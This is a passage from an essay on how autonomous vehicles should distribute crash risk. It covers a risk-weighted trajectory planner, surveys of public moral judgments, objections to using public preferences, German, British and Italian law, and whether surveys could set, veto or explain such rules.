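Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this idea into working software. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability *p* of a collision by the harm *H* it would cause, taken at the most dangerous moment. *H* runs from 0 to 1. The researchers used US crash data to estimate it from speed, mass, angle and point of impact, with separate formulas for vehicle occupants and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender.

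The planner then rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available. It will stay behind a cyclist, for instance, if overtaking would be too dangerous. It ranks the remaining paths by their cost in risk, comfort and travel time, and considers only risk when no acceptable path is left. The risk cost is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

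(The published equation repeats J<sub>B</sub> in the last term, but it is clear from the text that this should be J<sub>R</sub>.) J<sub>B</sub> is the average risk across all road users, and J<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between them. J<sub>M</sub> depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J<sub>R</sub> reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger, though never to zero. The *w*s are weights that someone has to choose.

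A simplified example shows how much depends on them. A car carrying one passenger is about to pass a cyclist and can take one of three paths. The risks are invented and given in thousandths, and the example leaves out the last two terms.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Cost with both weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
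| Further away | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Close, with oncoming traffic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The first path has the lowest average risk, but the planner ranks the second higher whenever the weight on equality is more than an eighth of the weight on average risk. With equal weights, it also ranks the third path above the first, although the third is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The planner wouldn't choose the third path here, because the second is better on both counts, but it might if the second were blocked.

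Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all the principles equally, as an example, and ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a planner based only on the risk to the car. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, their planner lowered the risks to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it raised those to the car. But in the accidents that occurred, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under both planners. The researchers attribute this to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. The main evidence that the planner protects vulnerable people therefore comes from its own estimates of risk. The simulation did not test the responsibility principle, because the other road users did not react to the car.

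That principle would be hard to apply. Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) objects to an example from the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, in which a cyclist runs a red light in front of an automated vehicle. In nearly a dozen US states, cyclists may go through a red light after slowing down and checking that it is safe. A planner that held every cyclist who did so responsible would therefore blame some who were riding legally. It also couldn't tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge.

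They want a social consensus among all road users to set the weights, and propose user studies as the next step. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's perspective, which adds the question of whose perspective to use. Public preferences could help answer such questions, but most dilemma surveys did not cover them. The Moral Machine results don't show how much extra total risk people would accept in exchange for dividing risk more equally. Krügel and Uhl came much closer to measuring this with a survey in which people positioned a car between two other road users.

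A regulator could set weights only in software that uses them. If a single neural network turns sensor data directly into a path, there may be no separate weight for equality to inspect or change. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on such "end-to-end" systems introduces risks.

### Can researchers find out what the public wants?

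People's answers about ordinary driving are no easier to measure than their answers about dilemmas. Veljko Dubljević and colleagues study everyday decisions because, as he says in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, accidents often stem from small choices such as rolling past a stop sign. They assume in their model that people judge a driver's character, whether the driver follows the rules, and what happens as a result.

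In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 274 people with degrees in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school. The parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up, and then either arrives on time or has a minor accident. Participants rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. Following the rules raised the rating by 2.7 points on average, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. The moral theory a participant favoured made no detectable difference to these effects, and Dubljević concluded that the findings could be generalised.

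*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that. The researchers gave slightly adapted versions of the same stories to 457 professional ethicists, as text or video clips.

| Change in the driver's rating | 2025, text | 2026, text | 2026, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rather than bad character | +2.1 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Following the rules | +2.7 | −1.4 | +1.7 |
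| Good outcome | +1.1 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Readers in 2026 rated drivers who followed the rules lower than drivers who broke them. The earlier study had found the opposite with nearly the same text and similar respondents. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. They suggest that ethicists may have seen the violations as minor or justified, but that does not explain why the philosophers in 2025 did not see them that way. Until somebody can explain the reversal, these ratings are a poor basis for deciding how strictly a car should follow traffic rules.

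In a further experiment, 146 students watched similar scenes in a room with 360-degree projection. They rated drivers who followed the rules about 0.9 points higher, and good character again had the largest effect, at around 3 points. It isn't obvious how to apply the finding about character to vehicles, because the drivers in the stories were human and the bad ones included a parent who abused a child. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that cars could show something like good character through gentle braking or courtesy at junctions, which may be sensible but is quite different from what they tested.

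The second premise is therefore true of only some questions. Most people wanted cars to ignore gender under several different wordings of the question, but support for ignoring age fell from 77% to 41% as researchers described the alternative more concretely. Anyone who wants to base a rule on public opinion has to show that opinion on that point is stable enough to use.

### Do people's preferences have authority?

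The philosopher John Harris argued in 2020 that even knowing what the public wants would settle nothing about what vehicles should do. Paulo and colleagues examine his objections at length. Harris first accuses the Moral Machine's designers of ignoring the law. In an English case from 1884, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy to save themselves, and a court convicted them of murder. Harris infers from this that a car may not expose innocent road users to death or injury to spare its occupants a risk. He also cites the case of conjoined twins in Manchester, in which judges allowed surgeons to kill the weaker twin to save the stronger, but only after a long legal process.

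Paulo and colleagues reply that the twins case weakened the old rule that necessity is no defence to murder. German law also excuses some killings that it does not justify, such as when a drowning sailor pushes another off a plank that can carry only one. More importantly, legislatures can change the law, and citizens' preferences are a legitimate reason to do so within constitutional limits. Rejecting a preference merely because it conflicts with current law would be circular, since one could equally reject the law for conflicting with the preference.

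They add that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas a legislature would regulate vehicles in advance. If the law forbids a car to choose between two people, both may die when one could have been saved. Paulo and colleagues think this is a serious loss to accept for the sake of keeping the law free of blame, because car traffic, unlike shipwreck, is an everyday matter. The state's duty under European human rights law to protect people from avoidable dangers might even require such a choice.

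Harris's other, more serious objection is that public morality develops over a long time through history, art, culture and personal experience, and that quick clicks in an online game are no substitute for it. He compares asking a majority what is right to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer.

Part of the reply is that experts' intuitions are no more reliable. Paulo and colleagues cite research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise protects people from being influenced by the order or wording of moral questions. But this shows only that philosophers' intuitions can be unreliable too, not that a player's click is a considered judgment.

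The comparison with the shape of the Earth works only if we treat preferences as evidence of what is right. The argument that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it does not depend on that assumption. Residents may have a right to influence how fast cars go past their houses even if their vote does not establish the correct speed limit. Harris's objection does not refute that argument, but it does show that a quick answer in a game is a poor way to exercise such a right.

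Even that claim has limits. Paulo and colleagues describe a hypothetical population in which 70% of people are elderly and vote for cars to spare the elderly over the young. The majority would be using its numbers to shift danger onto an identifiable minority, and being outvoted would give the young no reason to accept the result.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object to the comparison with trolley cases. Suryana and colleagues cite them among critics who think vehicles are unlikely to face such stark choices. Nyholm and Smids also note that trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, while a manufacturer has to answer for what its vehicles do. This affects how much authority survey answers should have, because a player who sacrifices a pedestrian never has to defend that choice to the pedestrian's family or in court, and might want a different rule if he did.

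Defenders of unrealistic cases reply that philosophers learn from the contrast between two cases. If people accept hitting a jaywalker but not a lawful pedestrian in the same artificial scene, the scene's artificial features can't explain the difference. Paulo and colleagues find this reply promising but unsettled. Even if it works, the comparison shows only that lawfulness matters to people, not how much weight it should have when the car estimates a 70% chance that the light was red.

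Awad and colleagues make a weaker claim than the one Harris attacks. They want policymakers to be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of differences in moral preferences between countries. Their claim hardly depends on the third premise, because a regulator could want to predict an outcry without giving public opinion any moral weight. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's designers, has since gone slightly further. Paulo and colleagues quote him as regretting that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences before the German experts decided, especially on questions where the experts disagreed.

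Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane propose a middle course called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Public attitudes are one input to a deliberation meant to bring those attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical theories into coherence. The three would give attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree about the ethics, and less where the main theories agree.

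A committee could apply this approach to the Moral Machine results. It could discard the preference for sparing executives over homeless people, however many players shared it, because hardly any ethical theory supports valuing an executive's life more. It could keep the preference for saving more people, which many theories support when the car must harm someone either way. Public opinion would have the most influence on questions of age, where theories conflict because a child has more years to lose but every person has an equal claim to protection.

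People's answers about age also vary most with the question asked, so at least in this case, the method relies most on surveys where they are least dependable. The committee would also have to decide which disagreements are reasonable, which a survey cannot settle. Still, the proposal explains why a regulator may follow some popular preferences and reject others. Neither always following the majority nor Harris's outright rejection can explain this.

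### What German, British and Italian law require

Germany has gone furthest in writing an answer into law, starting with a group of experts appointed by the federal transport minister. This group, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules. Rule 7 gives human life priority over other interests, so vehicles must accept damage to property or harm to animals if that prevents injury to people. The strongest preference in the Moral Machine was also for sparing people over animals.

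Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It therefore conflicts with players' preference for the young, whom they spared in about three-quarters of pairs. But this does not show that most people would reject the rule, because players could not ask the car to ignore age.

The same rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These provisions look inconsistent when a car could swerve away from five people and hit one. One way to reconcile them is to consider everyone's position before the crash. If nobody knows whether they will be among the five or the one, a policy of hitting fewer people lowers everybody's risk, and adopting it sacrifices no identifiable person. That argument fails for people who are nearly always alone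 on the pavement. Rule 9 gives them some protection because it also bars those who take part in creating the risk from sacrificing people who do not.

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act made part of this binding law in 2021. It came from the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, which aimed to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of their importance and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

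The section does not mention numbers or uninvolved people, so it is narrower than rule 9 and does not settle how to choose between harming five people and harming one. It is also unclear how far the ban on personal characteristics extends. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die in the same collision. A planner that used this fact to predict harm more accurately would protect the elderly but would also weigh people by age. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting harm only from the physics of the collision and whether a vehicle protects the person.

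Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to publish safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. It has no rule about whom a vehicle should hit. Suryana and colleagues point out that similar United Nations benchmarks cover situations such as another car cutting in, where good driving benefits everyone. Their point also applies to the Act, since a vehicle could be much safer than a careful human and still put most of the remaining risk on cyclists. The Act does not prevent the safety principles from covering how vehicles distribute risk, though.

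The Italian government approved a draft reform of the highway code on 13 October 2026. According to Giornale di Brescia's *Se il volante passa all’intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?*, the draft defines automated and fully automated vehicles and makes a human "controllore" (controller) responsible for the vehicle even while it drives itself. The controller must also intervene in emergencies. The article points out that naming someone to answer for an accident does not determine who may choose the vehicle's principles beforehand. A controller also cannot decide what the car should do in the moment if it has a second or less to steer.

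### Setting a rule, vetoing one and explaining one

The conclusion that policy should "reflect" public opinion can mean three things, and each makes different demands on the evidence.

Setting the rule is the most demanding use of public answers. Software needs an answer for every combination of circumstances, so it isn't enough to know that people favour children and larger groups. The manufacturer must also know whether they would spare one child or two adults, and how that changes if the child has only a 60% chance of being hit. In the example of the cyclist, it would need to know whether people give equality more or less than an eighth of the weight they give to average risk. A small error in that estimate could make every car in the fleet act against the public's preference.

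The answers would also have to stay valid for as long as the rule is in force. Individuals change their minds from week to week, but many of those changes cancel out. A shift in the whole public's view over several years matters more, and Paulo and colleagues think one may happen. While most drivers are human, people compare automated cars with human error, but once automated cars are normal, the accidents they still cause will attract more attention. A rule that seemed acceptable in 2023 might not be in 2033. No existing survey of dilemmas meets these requirements, and Sütfeld and colleagues themselves say that such studies are not meant as a blueprint for vehicles.

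A public veto would require less precise surveys. Experts would draft a rule, and the regulator would drop it if most people found it unacceptable, so a survey would only have to show whether a majority objected. Suppose 80% of people would reject a rule. If they answered as inconsistently as people did when researchers repeated dilemmas after a week, a survey would still show about 75% against it. If a change of wording then lowered that figure by 16 points, the size of the change in one comparison about age, the survey would still show about 59% against the rule. But if only 55% of people would reject it, the same change would reverse the result. A veto is therefore practical where opinion is lopsided, as it is on favouring men over women, but unreliable where opinion is close.

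Before public opposition could veto a rule, researchers would have to ask people about that rule directly. They would also have to include pedestrians and others who never bought the car, and check that opinion had not changed before the rule took effect. Even then, people might reject every rule proposed. For example, they might oppose both cars that favour children and cars that ignore age once they see what each would do. A majority should also not be able to veto a rule that protects a minority's basic rights, so courts and constitutions would still have to limit the veto.

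The third use is to explain a rule already chosen. Sütfeld and colleagues say that their studies can show where moral intuitions conflict with regulations. A German official could use the Moral Machine this way even though its players don't represent the public. Its results give good reason to expect that many people will ask why a car can't favour a child, and the official can prepare an answer.

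For this purpose, people's reasons matter more than exactly how many people hold them. If one person in ten has a particular objection and would mention it when asked, a random sample of 30 people has a 96% chance of including at least one who raises it, though that sample would be far too small to base a rule on. Answers can also be fairly unstable and still be useful, because an official can address an objection even if the interviewee later drops it.

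The dilemmas can mislead people about what the vehicles do. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey study, warns that current debates raise problematic expectations of automated vehicles. Someone who has played the Moral Machine might reasonably assume that a car can identify doctors. So an official who explains why cars ignore social status should also explain that the cars' sensors can't detect it.

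Researchers could test an explanation by giving it to a random half of respondents and comparing how many in each half accept the rule. If most people who receive the explanation still reject the rule, the regulator has better grounds for a veto than first reactions would provide.
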